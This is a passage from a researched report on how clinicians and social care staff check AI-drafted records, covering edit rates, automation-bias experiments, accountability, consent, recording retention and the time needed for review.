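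Others keep the draft but rewrite most of it, like the UC Davis physician who changed an average of 69.3% of the words. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine about why they edit drafts. One psychiatry clinician called the drafted assessments and plans "severely lacking", because psychiatric work depends on inferring what patients mean as well as what they say. In social work, Morgan told the CELCIS webinar that staff new to the tool might have to rewrite some records entirely, and that he was content for this to take as long as writing from scratch.

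This is evidence that professionals don't sign whatever appears on the screen. It is weaker evidence of how well they check the drafts they keep, because a doctor can reject a reply within seconds for sounding wrong, without comparing any facts with the patient's file.

Discarding a message is also easy, since the doctor can type two lines instead, whereas a therapist who discards a ten-page funding report loses an afternoon of work. The Stanford figure therefore probably overstates how readily people would reject a long document. The 2023 drafts also came from a much weaker model than those available now.

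### What an edit rate can mean

An edit rate is the share of a draft's words that the reviewer changed before signing. Employers may find it attractive because software can calculate it for every document at almost no cost. However, a low rate may mean either that the draft was good or that the reviewer had not read it properly.

Edit rates also count words and ignore what they mean. If a nurse corrects a 300-word draft to say that a man "cannot" swallow tablets safely, rather than "can", she changes one word, or 0.3% of the note, and may prevent him from choking. Another nurse deletes 60 words about the weather from a draft of the same length. Her edit rate is 25% by the UC Davis supplier's formula, which divides the number of edits by the length of the final note.

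High edit rates are just as hard to interpret. The three ear, nose and throat specialists in the UC Davis pilot rated 26 drafts and reported no quality concerns. Yet in the 21 notes from that specialty with editing data, the median change was 34.4% of the words. The samples are small, and the rated drafts were not necessarily the same notes, but it looks as though these doctors rewrote a lot of text they considered accurate.

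The Irvine interviews suggest why. Of the 30 clinicians, 17 talked about editing to keep the record accurate, 26 about making notes more professional or quicker to review, and 25 about billing, legal or evidentiary requirements. Guo and colleagues had shown them examples of each kind of edit, so the counts show which reasons clinicians recognised rather than how often each one applies. Even so, the number of edits is a poor measure of how many errors were corrected.

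Morgan's council requires people to edit every note and has line managers carry out checks. The editing rule makes it clear that the social worker owns the record, but it doesn't ensure careful checking, because a tired person can comply with a trivial edit, such as moving a comma.

Changes in editing over time are more useful. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for shifts in the share of notes that people edit heavily or not at all, as an early sign that people have become less vigilant. If a physiotherapist's average edit rate falls from 20% to 2% in three months, a manager has good reason to ask why.

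Morgan said that his council's tool adapts to a user's style when they rewrite records inside it, so a falling rate could instead mean that the drafts have improved. To find out, someone would have to compare a sample of signed notes with the source record, or put known mistakes into test drafts and see who finds them.

### How far the health findings apply to care work

Reviewers differ greatly in how much they check, and this seems to hold across professions. Physicians vary in how many words they change, and social workers in how many minutes they spend. An organisation's staff average could easily hide a few people who hardly check at all.

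The error rates are much less likely to apply in other settings. The UC Davis physicians volunteered for the pilot and worked in clinics, whereas social workers record in people's homes, sometimes with several family members shouting over one another. Bruff said that recordings made in hospitals generally led to poor output. The figures also describe one product in the summer of 2024. A current tool might do considerably better in a quiet room, but a care provider could not infer from that how well it would work in a noisy home.

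Care documents also depend on different facts from medical ones. A doctor can check a drug dose against the prescription, but there may be no second record of how a woman managed the stairs or what she said about moving house. Guo and colleagues found that clinicians often shortened, moved or removed social details, such as a patient's transport needs, and they suggest these details may be secondary to the immediate diagnosis. In a support plan, however, transport may determine whether someone can get to work.

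Judgements of harm differ for the same reason. One UC Davis draft omitted a discussion of home safety and a recommendation for assisted living. The physician scored this omission 3 out of 5, which kept the draft out of the 5.3% with potentially serious errors. An aged care assessor would probably consider the omitted content the most important part of the visit. Care workers might have rated more of the drafts as having serious errors, though they might also have been less strict about some medical details.

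Long reports are even harder to compare. The health studies mostly cover short notes from a single encounter, which the signer can often check from memory the same day. A functional assessment may combine several visits, old reports and test scores. Nobody can remember all of that, so a reviewer who works from memory will probably miss more.

Direct studies of AI drafting in care are still very small. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI scribe to four social workers who supported older people at home in South Korea, and followed the social workers for two weeks. The social workers said the scribe's output included information they had missed in client interviews. Checking a draft against the recording can therefore reveal the professional's omissions as well as the software's, but only if the service still has the recording.

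## Experiments on why people accept wrong automated advice

Unlike edit rates, experiments can show whether a clinician agreed with an AI draft or just went along with it, because the researchers know which advice is wrong.

### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, people make a series of judgements, such as how suspicious a breast scan looks. Some also see automated advice, which the researchers have made wrong in certain cases. The rest judge the same cases without advice. If 20% of the unaided group get a case wrong but 50% of those who saw wrong advice do, the advice probably accounts for the 30-point gap. Without the unaided group, every mistake that matched the advice would look like automation bias.

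Other researchers have each person answer first, see the advice, and then decide whether to change the answer. This shows when people give up a right answer for a wrong one, which is over-reliance. It also shows when they reject correct advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls under-reliance. A therapist who deleted every AI draft unread would never over-rely on one, but she would get no benefit from the tool. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore argues that a test of whether people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone.

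Researchers also distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. A person makes an error of commission by following wrong advice when other information contradicts it. Dana's therapist would make one by leaving in the claim that Dana can't prepare meals. An error of omission is failing to notice a problem because the system didn't point it out, as the therapist would if she didn't notice that the falls were missing.

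### From flight simulators to mammograms

Much of the early research concerned aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and press a button whenever certain events occurred. Half had a computer aid that announced the events. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

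The aid announced nothing for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of those six instructions.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid helped on most events but did harm on the few where only the person could have caught the problem, so looking only at the overall score would have made it seem a success.

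The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people can distrust a tool and still leave the job to it.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises two later reviews that found the same problem in other fields. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and attributed over-reliance to where people direct their attention. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed mainly clinical decision support systems, and reported how often automation bias occurred and what made it more or less likely.

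*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

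These figures compare results with right suggestions to results with wrong ones, not to unaided work. Part of the gap reflects how much the right suggestions helped, so the harm from the wrong ones is smaller than the full gap. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided baseline. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites another study, in which systematically biased AI predictions cut clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3%.

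### Experiments with language models

Language models give advice in sentences, often with reasons and references, so their advice resembles an AI draft more than a gauge alarm does. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. After each answer, they saw a language model's answer and the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported the model's answer, and could then change their own answer.

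Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The researchers did not plant errors, but the model was wrong on about one in eight of the 192 questions that three physicians rated.

When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Their behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one source backed the model:

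| Situation | A source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: switched to the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

These physicians nearly always resisted wrong answers that seemed to lack support, so they were not deferring blindly. They checked the sources and were misled by them. References may therefore not make AI drafts safe. A real study that seems to support a wrong recommendation could be more persuasive than the invented one in Dana's report, which a quick search would expose.

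The most alarming figure is based on small numbers, however, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the citations. The wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been the harder ones. No group looked at the questions a second time without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from thinking again.

Few randomised trials have yet measured automation bias with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites one in which physicians who used a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a randomised breast imaging simulation in which 20 residents (doctors in specialist training) read written cases rather than scans. Residents with more training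 were much less susceptible to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), although the researchers say larger studies should confirm this.

Training and experience probably help, but the mammography results suggest that they don't fully protect anyone from accepting wrong advice. They may also help less in care work, because a radiologist can draw on thousands of earlier scans to read a new one, but a social worker can't know from experience what a particular mother said about moving house.

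### Studies that found little bias

Some studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked both with and without an AI system. The system displayed a prediction for each case and was not a chatbot. By the strictest definition of harm, in which a pathologist adopted a wrong prediction and lost accuracy, harm occurred in 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations (0.2%).

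That 0.2% rate is low largely because the AI system was wrong only 120 times. If all 12 harmful adoptions were among those 120 errors, pathologists adopted about one in ten wrong predictions to the patient's detriment. This is still far better than the mammography result, and it suggests that specialists can use a good system and still use their own judgment. But a service whose drafts contained more errors could not expect a rate as low as 0.2%.

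*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics that examined physicians' written notes. The researchers worried that physicians would adopt the chatbot's assessments wholesale, so they tested whether a classifier could tell the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The classifier did little better than chance. The two groups also did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

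This is reassuring about wholesale copying but less so about individual errors, because a few copied mistakes would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes. The physicians also saw the patients themselves, which gave them an independent source of information that someone signing a colleague's AI draft would lack.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered difficult questions after seeing an AI model's two most likely answers. When the model was right, their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 5.3 points higher than without help, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper treats this asymmetry as a sign of over-reliance. That seems too harsh, because people did no worse with wrong suggestions than without help.

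People can also ignore good advice. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. Automation bias cannot explain that result, but under-reliance may.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Divided attention is the oldest explanation. People who have several things to do give less attention to whatever a machine seems to be handling, and Parasuraman and Manzey found that they skip independent checks more when their mental load is high. The flight simulator results fit this explanation only partly. If the aid had freed students to concentrate on the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than students without it, but they did not, and they reported putting in just as much effort.

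Applying this explanation to document review is an inference. It is plausible because some social workers skimmed drafts under extreme time pressure, but the interviews with them can't show that the pressure caused missed errors. Researchers could test this directly by having reviewers check the same flawed draft with and without interruptions.

Many people suspect that fluent text also makes reviewers less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but notes that none of the studies it identified tested it directly. A direct test would need to give people the same wrong claim in polished and clumsy versions. Bokov and colleagues cite related evidence from a study in which a language model's explanations increased physicians' agreement with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained errors.

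Okumura's own experiments show why confident wording is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. He gave four language models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. When asked to examine the evidence academically, the models withheld a causal judgement in at least 91.7% of responses. When asked for practical advice on the same evidence, they withheld one in no more than 18.3%. A therapist who asks for a funding report is asking for practical advice, so she may get "Dana's brain injury prevents her from cooking safely" when the only evidence is that Dana once left a stove on.

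Anchoring is the tendency for people's later judgements to stay close to the first version they see. A reviewer who starts with "unable to prepare meals" may end up with "needs significant help to prepare meals", when her own notes would have led her to "cooks with someone present". Anchoring may be why most of the Seoul emergency physicians ended up closer to the AI draft than to their own earlier notes, though that study can't confirm it.

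Anchoring also can't fully explain why people accept wrong advice. The dermatology physicians gave their own answer before they saw the model's, so theirs was the first one they had in mind. They still abandoned it in 15 of the 23 cases where they were right and a source seemed to support the model's wrong answer.

Errors may also be too rare to keep people alert. Someone who has read 30 accurate notes has little reason to expect the next to be wrong. Yet none of these experiments isolates the effect of rarity. The flight aid failed on a fixed number of events, and the mammography suggestions were wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases, a rate that should have made the radiologists suspicious but evidently didn't. It is therefore still an inference that rare errors make people less alert when they check documents. If the inference is right, experiments with many planted errors will make reviewers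 look more careful than they are at work, and reviewers will check drafts less carefully as the drafts improve.

Experiments more strongly support the idea that omissions are hard to notice. In the flight simulator, all the students faced the same six unannounced events, and those with an aid missed over 13 times as many as those without. General inattention can't explain the difference, because the students without an aid almost never missed an event.

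Applying this to documents requires a small extrapolation. The students had the right information on the same screen, in a gauge that had moved into its red zone. Nothing on the page shows Dana's therapist that the falls are missing, so she has to remember them or open her notes. Reviewers of AI drafts could therefore easily do worse than the students.

### Whether being answerable makes people check

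Regulators rely heavily on the idea that someone who must answer for a document will check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested a version of this idea with a simulated flight task and an imperfect computer aid. Some students were accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for a narrower part of the job, such as how quickly they responded or how well they tracked the target. A control group was not accountable for any of these.

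Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this benefit. The researchers attributed errors of omission to lapses in vigilance, and errors of commission partly to people not considering other information and partly to a belief that the aid had better judgement.

So it matters what a person has to answer for. A social worker whose manager asks only whether her notes were in on time is like the students who had to answer for speed, even if she accepts responsibility for the notes' accuracy by signing them.

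*Automation bias*, an earlier paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a less encouraging result from professional pilots flying simulated flights in computerised cockpits. Imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors, but this finding came from an analysis after the fact. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

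The pilots may have differed from the students because they already felt accountable for flying safely, so a researcher's extra demand added little. Registered care professionals are probably more like the pilots. If so, reminding an occupational therapist that she is accountable for her reports will have little effect, because she already knows it.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose decision aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. Accountability seems to have prevented the extra errors associated with the less reliable aid, at least in a short task.

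In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation. In both, a researcher was present as an authority figure, which is seldom true when a support worker finishes notes at home. Wilkins therefore ran a computer game with 40 people and no authority figure in the room. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half thought nobody was collecting data. The groups' scores differed significantly, but so did their beliefs about the whole exercise. Expecting an interview may therefore not have caused the difference in scores, and it is also unknown how long such effects last.

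Wilkins cites a 1999 review of research on accountability between people, which found that it usually worked best when people knew about it before they decided and did not know their audience. A complaint six months later may expose a bad check, but it comes too late to improve it. Care professionals also usually know their audience, and may write what they expect a funder or manager to want.

Accountability can have another drawback. In a marketing experiment, *Do the Right Thing* found that it made people more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. A reviewer who knows she must defend a report could defend it more firmly even if it is wrong.

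### Warnings and training

Many services rely on a notice telling users to check AI output. Skitka's second experiment tested something similar with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the computer aid. Separately, the researchers told one group of students that they could check the aid and another that they must. A third group also had to check it, but the researchers told them that people tend to over-rely on such aids and explained errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them.

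The "Verify" prompt did not significantly reduce the number of wrong instructions students followed. Of six wrong instructions, students who were told they could check followed an average of 3.84, and those who were told they must check followed 3.31. Students who had learned about the errors in a short lesson followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group but still more than four in ten.

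None of this reduced errors of omission. Even the students who knew about these errors missed about as many unannounced events as everyone else. A course that teaches staff about automation bias may therefore help them remove invented statements without helping them notice what a draft has left out.

Adding a second person didn't reduce either kind of error. The co-pilots had to solve arithmetic problems while watching the gauges, so their attention was divided, as a team leader's may be when reviewing reports between meetings. The experiment shows only that adding a second reviewer doesn't guarantee a better check.

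### Explanations and incentives

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports that Bansal and colleagues (2021) found explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations did not make teams of people and AI more accurate than showing people only the answer and the system's confidence in it. In a 2023 clinical study that Bokov and colleagues cite, visual explanations also failed to remove the harm from biased AI advice.

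Explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking easier. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) discusses research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treat over-reliance as a choice. In their view, a sensible person won't check advice if checking takes more effort than the risk of a mistake seems to justify. They found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and that people engaged with them more often when better performance earned a higher reward.

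In a care report, a paragraph explaining why Dana needs 15 hours of support would only give the therapist more fluent text to assess. A link to the line in her notes that mentions the stove would take her seconds to check. But the dermatology results still apply, so she would have to ask whether that line supports the claim or only concerns the same subject.

Changing what people gain from checking can also help. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports an experiment with 180 participants in which new incentives significantly reduced over-reliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI. The paper attributes over-reliance partly to the usual set-up, in which people have little to gain from thinking for themselves. This fits the accountability results, since in both cases people checked more when accuracy had consequences for them.

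### Other opinions and committing first

Another approach is to show people a second opinion alongside the AI's recommendation. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in three randomised experiments, reported in *Does More Advice Help?*. People accepted wrong AI advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI model. When people could choose when to ask for a peer's opinion, over-reliance sometimes fell without an increase in rejected correct advice.

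*Beyond Recommender* (2024) found a similar trade-off when an AI system played devil's advocate against people's views. Over-reliance fell, but people also began to doubt correct predictions that matched their own views. In document review, a nurse might change a correct dose because a second tool questioned it.

*Show me the evidence* (2026) groups such remedies into those that help people understand the AI system, such as explanations, and those that make them consider the evidence for themselves. Having people commit to a judgement before they see the AI system's answer is in the second group. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested several designs of this kind, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Taken together, the designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. These ratings matter because staff who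 dislike a step will find ways round it.

People can commit to their own answer before seeing the AI system's and still benefit from AI. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which some clinicians used AI before giving their own opinion and others used it afterwards. Both groups diagnosed more accurately than clinicians with conventional resources. The dermatology physicians also committed first and became more accurate, but they abandoned some right answers, which shows that a first answer gives little protection when the AI system's case looks convincing.

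These experiments asked people for a diagnosis or a single choice, which takes seconds to record. It is less obvious what someone should record before reading a ten-page AI draft, and writing the full assessment first would remove the reason for using AI. A therapist could note her main findings and recommendation before opening the draft. If Dana's therapist had written down "two falls since March", she could have checked the draft for the falls and would have had a better chance of noticing that they were missing.

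## Deciding what AI may draft, who checks it and how long that takes

A therapist needs her employer to give her time to write down her findings before she opens an AI draft, and she can compare the draft with a recording only if the recording still exists. Employers need to settle both points before anyone uses a tool, and they also need to decide which documents AI may draft.

### Which documents AI may draft

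Councils disagree about when social workers may use AI transcription. According to CASCAIDr, some councils in the Ada Lovelace study ruled it out for statutory assessments, decisions about mental capacity, and safeguarding (protecting people from abuse and neglect), and kept it for lower-stakes work or meetings between professionals. Others allowed or encouraged it in statutory work, as long as the person consented and the social worker reviewed the output.

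The case for a ban is that mistakes in these documents can do serious harm and the quality of review is unpredictable. In England and Wales, a capacity assessment tests whether someone can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. If a man says "I suppose I'd ring my daughter" after a long pause and two prompts, a summary stating that he "would contact his daughter in an emergency" leaves out most of what the assessor needs. If she skims the summary for two minutes and signs it, the wrong person may decide where he lives. A ban would prevent that particular error even when the assessor is too tired to check carefully.

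A lawyer quoted in Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* similarly wants AI to support administrative tasks while the social worker develops the care plan. The lawyer is concerned that some staff use AI uncritically to complete parts of plans.

However, statutory documents are often long, so they offer some of the largest time savings. Exact words also matter most in these documents, and a transcript would preserve the "I suppose" that a social worker taking notes by hand might lose. Stephen Morgan told the CELCIS webinar that he started the Dumfries and Galloway pilot in the adult support and protection team because its work was statutory and complex and it had many vacancies. The pilot is evidence that staff can use a scribe for such work and save time, but the hours saved don't show whether the records were accurate.

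A ban also protects people less than it seems to, because a social worker who writes a capacity assessment by hand will still read earlier case notes that AI may have drafted.

Employers would do better to limit AI drafting by task than by document. BASW's *Generative AI and Social Work* (2025) advises social workers to match their scrutiny to the importance of the task, so recommendations generated from assessment notes need more scrutiny than a transcript of a routine meeting. An employer could allow an AI transcript of a capacity interview but require the assessor to write the findings and conclusion herself. This would save her less time than a full AI draft would, and she would still have to check important quotations against the audio, because speech recognition appears less accurate for people with dementia or speech impairments.

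This line is harder to enforce than a ban. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises discussions with suppliers, sector bodies and councils, including a session that 54 people attended in August. Contributors were unsure where transcription ends and inference begins, that is, when software starts to interpret what someone said. An AI scribe that changes "I suppose" to "would" is probably making an inference.

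Some limits on using AI scribes depend on who is present. Social workers in the Ada Lovelace interviews said they wouldn't use one with someone who had paranoia or schizophrenia, and some children associate recording with police interviews. Some police forces prohibit AI transcription in joint meetings, so a child protection conference may need a human note-taker even if the council allows AI transcription.

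Employers should also decide which staff may use the tools. Lacey's contributors worried about students and newly qualified workers who use AI before they have learned to record and analyse. Luke Geoghegan, BASW's head of policy, similarly says in Social Care Today's *Luke Geoghegan at BASW on AI in social work* (2025) that people often learn to assess evidence by taking notes and writing them up. An employer could have new staff write their first few assessments without AI, though any specific number of assessments would be a guess.

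Reece (2025), a BASW officer, wants every employer to give social work teams a clear statement of acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI. With a rule such as "AI may write up your observations, but you must work out the hours", Dana's therapist would know that she may not ask a chatbot how many hours of support to recommend, whereas "Use AI responsibly" would leave her unsure.

### Unapproved tools

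People also use AI that nobody has approved. In Social Work England's survey, 40% of social workers had used AI with direction from their employer, but some had used generative AI without that direction. Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute said that some staff started using Microsoft Copilot under a council-wide licence, outside any pilot. Having a tool on a work laptop therefore doesn't mean that the employer has approved it for case records.

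BASW warns that a social worker's liability for an error increases if she used AI on a private device, or on a work device without specific permission. BASW's *Social Work Policy Panel newsletter December 2025* (2025) reports a speaker's advice that publicly available platforms are not secure and that social workers can't use them for casework.

Yet Lacey's contributors thought that banning or withholding AI might lead staff to use it secretly. They had no figures, but the concern is plausible because a ban doesn't reduce the paperwork and free chatbots are easy to reach. Secret use also makes checking harder, because the supervisor doesn't know that AI wrote the note, and it leaves the employer with no control over what information the chatbot stores. Staff are more likely to follow a strict rule for capacity assessments if they have an approved tool for other documents and can ask about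 doubtful cases without getting into trouble.

### Consent and refusal

UK organisations don't usually need explicit consent to use a scribe in someone's own care. According to NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, the likely legal bases are "public task" and "health and care" under data protection law, and implied consent under confidentiality law. Staff must still tell people about the scribe at the start of the session and give them a chance to object, and can't use it if they refuse. Ahpra's stricter rule for Australian health practitioners requires informed consent.

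Consent was the most prominent subject in Lacey's discussions in August 2026, and councils were still approaching it differently. In Dumfries and Galloway, people visited at home can refuse the scribe or ask the worker to turn it off halfway through. At office meetings, such as a child's planning meeting, the council tells people it is using the tool and relies on public task as its lawful basis.

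Few people there object, but Morgan said the refusals came from parents and carers, and that children may be more likely to conform because of the power imbalance. Adults who depend on a service may feel the same pressure, so a low refusal rate is weak evidence that people are happy with the tool.

A refusal can also cover more than the worker assumes. Bruff said that when someone didn't want to be recorded, social workers sometimes dictated their notes to the tool in the car afterwards. This ignores the refusal if the person objected to AI handling their information and not just to being recorded, so the worker needs to ask which they meant.

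*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note taking* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England, suggests that review matters a great deal to the public. Jed Meers of the University of York explained at the CELCIS webinar that each carer read one of three versions of a care needs assessment. The social worker took notes by hand, used an AI scribe and checked the summary, or used a scribe with no mention of a check. Ratings dropped on almost every measure when the version didn't mention a check. With a check, the scribe scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency but lower on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case.

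These carers were reacting to a scenario rather than to their own assessment. Still, many people who accept a scribe probably do so on the understanding that someone will read the result properly.

### What to keep so that checking is possible

An employer should keep the recording or transcript, the worker's own notes, the AI draft and the signed version. The reviewer needs the recording or transcript and the notes to check the draft, and anyone who later investigates a complaint needs to see what the reviewer had.

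The recording is the best evidence of what people said. A transcript is quicker to search, but it can't reveal the software's transcription errors. The worker's notes cover what a microphone misses, such as unopened post or an empty fridge. If she took no notes because the scribe was running, deleting the recording and transcript leaves only her memory.

The AI draft is the easiest of these records to lose, because people edit over it. Without a copy, nobody can tell whether the reviewer added an error or failed to remove one. Saving the tool's name and any instruction the worker typed also helps. Dana's therapist might need both if her report reached a tribunal.

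Privacy, however, is a reason to delete recordings, since a recording of a home visit may include a family row, a neighbour's diagnosis or a child in the next room. NHS England says that once a professional has signed off the summary as accurate and adequate, the organisation could delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Dumfries and Galloway has its supplier delete them within 90 days, and can request earlier deletion.

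Deleting a recording at sign-off makes sense if the sign-off was right, but if it was wrong, the organisation destroys the best evidence of the error. Even a 90-day retention period can be too short. If Dana's therapist recorded a visit in March and the funder rejected the report in August, the recording would be gone before anyone challenged the report.

How long an employer keeps a recording should therefore depend on the document. A few weeks may be enough for a progress note. For a funding report, the employer could justify keeping the recording until the funder has decided and the deadline for challenging the decision has passed. It could also keep a small sample of other recordings to monitor accuracy, which is the exception NHS England allows.

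Keeping recordings longer raises the risk of a leak, but it can also help the participant. She can ask for a copy of any recording the organisation still holds, and NHS England tells organisations to pause deletion once she has asked. Dana could then use the recording to show that she said she could cook with someone in the room.

Employers should store superseded drafts separately, label them clearly and limit who can open them. The draft containing invented suicidal ideation, for example, would be dangerous in a care file because a hurried colleague might take it as fact.

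### How long checking takes

Suppose a social worker signs 20 AI-drafted documents a week. Checking them would take 40 minutes if she spent two minutes on each, as some of the Ada Lovelace interviewees did, or 20 hours if she spent an hour on each, as others did. Twenty hours is more than two-thirds of the 29 hours a week that social workers in Research in Practice's report spent at a computer or on paperwork.

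A claimed time saving therefore means little without the checking time. In the table, each document is assumed to take 40 minutes to write by hand, or five minutes of the worker's time to draft with AI.

| Checking time per document | Checking time per week | Effect on the working week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 40 minutes | Saves 11 hours |
| 10 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | Saves 8 hours 20 minutes |
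| 30 minutes | 10 hours | Saves 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 20 hours | Costs 8 hours 20 minutes |

With these assumptions, the tool stops saving time once a check takes 35 minutes. The break-even point will differ between services, but the people who check least will always save the most time. An employer that praises staff for being quick with the tool may therefore be rewarding poor review.

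The same arithmetic applies to the saving of up to nine hours a week in Dumfries and Galloway. Spread over 20 documents, nine hours is 27 minutes each. If the figure doesn't allow for checking, spending 27 minutes checking each document would cancel the saving. If it does, the saving is real, but it would still matter whether staff spent two minutes or 20 checking each record. Morgan planned to repeat the council's earlier study of how staff spend their whole week, which should be more informative than an estimate of hours saved.

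Some documents need more checking than others. For illustration, checking 15 short notes at three minutes each, four longer records at 20 minutes each and one funding report at 90 minutes would take 3 hours 35 minutes. An employer could get better estimates by timing several experienced staff as they check real drafts against the source record. Staff could not listen to every recording in full, since an hour's visit takes about an hour to replay, so they would use the audio to check the statements that matter most.

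### Protecting the time

According to Parker, most social workers told the Ada Lovelace researchers that they could decide how to use the time they saved. That freedom may not last. Bruff had heard of junior managers who set how many people staff should see each week because staff now had a transcription tool. Professional Social Work reports that one manager wanted to test whether staff could go from one home visit a day to two.

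A second daily visit adds five visits a week and at least five records to check. The worker spends her saved hours on visits and travel, then has more drafts to review in the time left. One interviewee was seeing four times as many people a month. If each person generated the same number of records as before, she would have to spend four times as long checking them or check each one less carefully.

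Councils can unknowingly count the same saved hour towards two different uses. Cheshire West and Chester Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* tells staff that their AI scribe frees up time for direct contact with clients, "helping to successfully manage increasing caseloads". An hour spent on an extra case can't also be spent on longer conversations with existing clients, and an hour spent on either isn't available for checking what the scribe has drafted.

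Managers have a serious argument for higher caseloads. Someone on a waiting list may be getting no help, and a quick assessment with a clumsy sentence could do them more good than a perfect one next year. But this justifies giving extra cases only the time left after proper checks. Even then, the results can disappoint. Bruff described a council that adopted AI transcription to cut its backlog. Staff got through many more cases but still worked long hours and had poor-quality interactions with people. At another council, which wanted to improve work-life balance, staff were enthusiastic about logging off at 5pm.

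Parker argues that employers should protect the time AI saves so that staff can review drafts. BASW wants any spare capacity to go to relationship-based work, and opposes using it to justify higher caseloads or job cuts. In *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence*, addressed to health and council leaders in Scotland, McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) say they don't see AI on its own as a way to reduce headcount and want employers to involve trade unions early.

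These principles are good, but a busy manager can agree with them and still book the second visit. The workload calculation needs to include minutes for checking, as it does for travel. In the BASW survey that Research in Practice cites, 32% of social workers spent no time on reflective practice in a week, which suggests that important work gets missed when no time is set aside for it.

### Who answers for what

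Responsibility should follow what each person or organisation controls.

| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Their own observations, the final wording and the signature | Accurate facts, sound reasons, and speaking up when they can't check properly |
| Supervisor | Deadlines, case allocation and questions in supervision | Leaving enough time to check, and acting on signs of careless review |
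| Employer | The choice of tool, permitted uses, training and retention | Whether careful checking is possible in an ordinary week |
| Supplier | The software's design and updates | Known faults, warnings about changes, and deletion on request |

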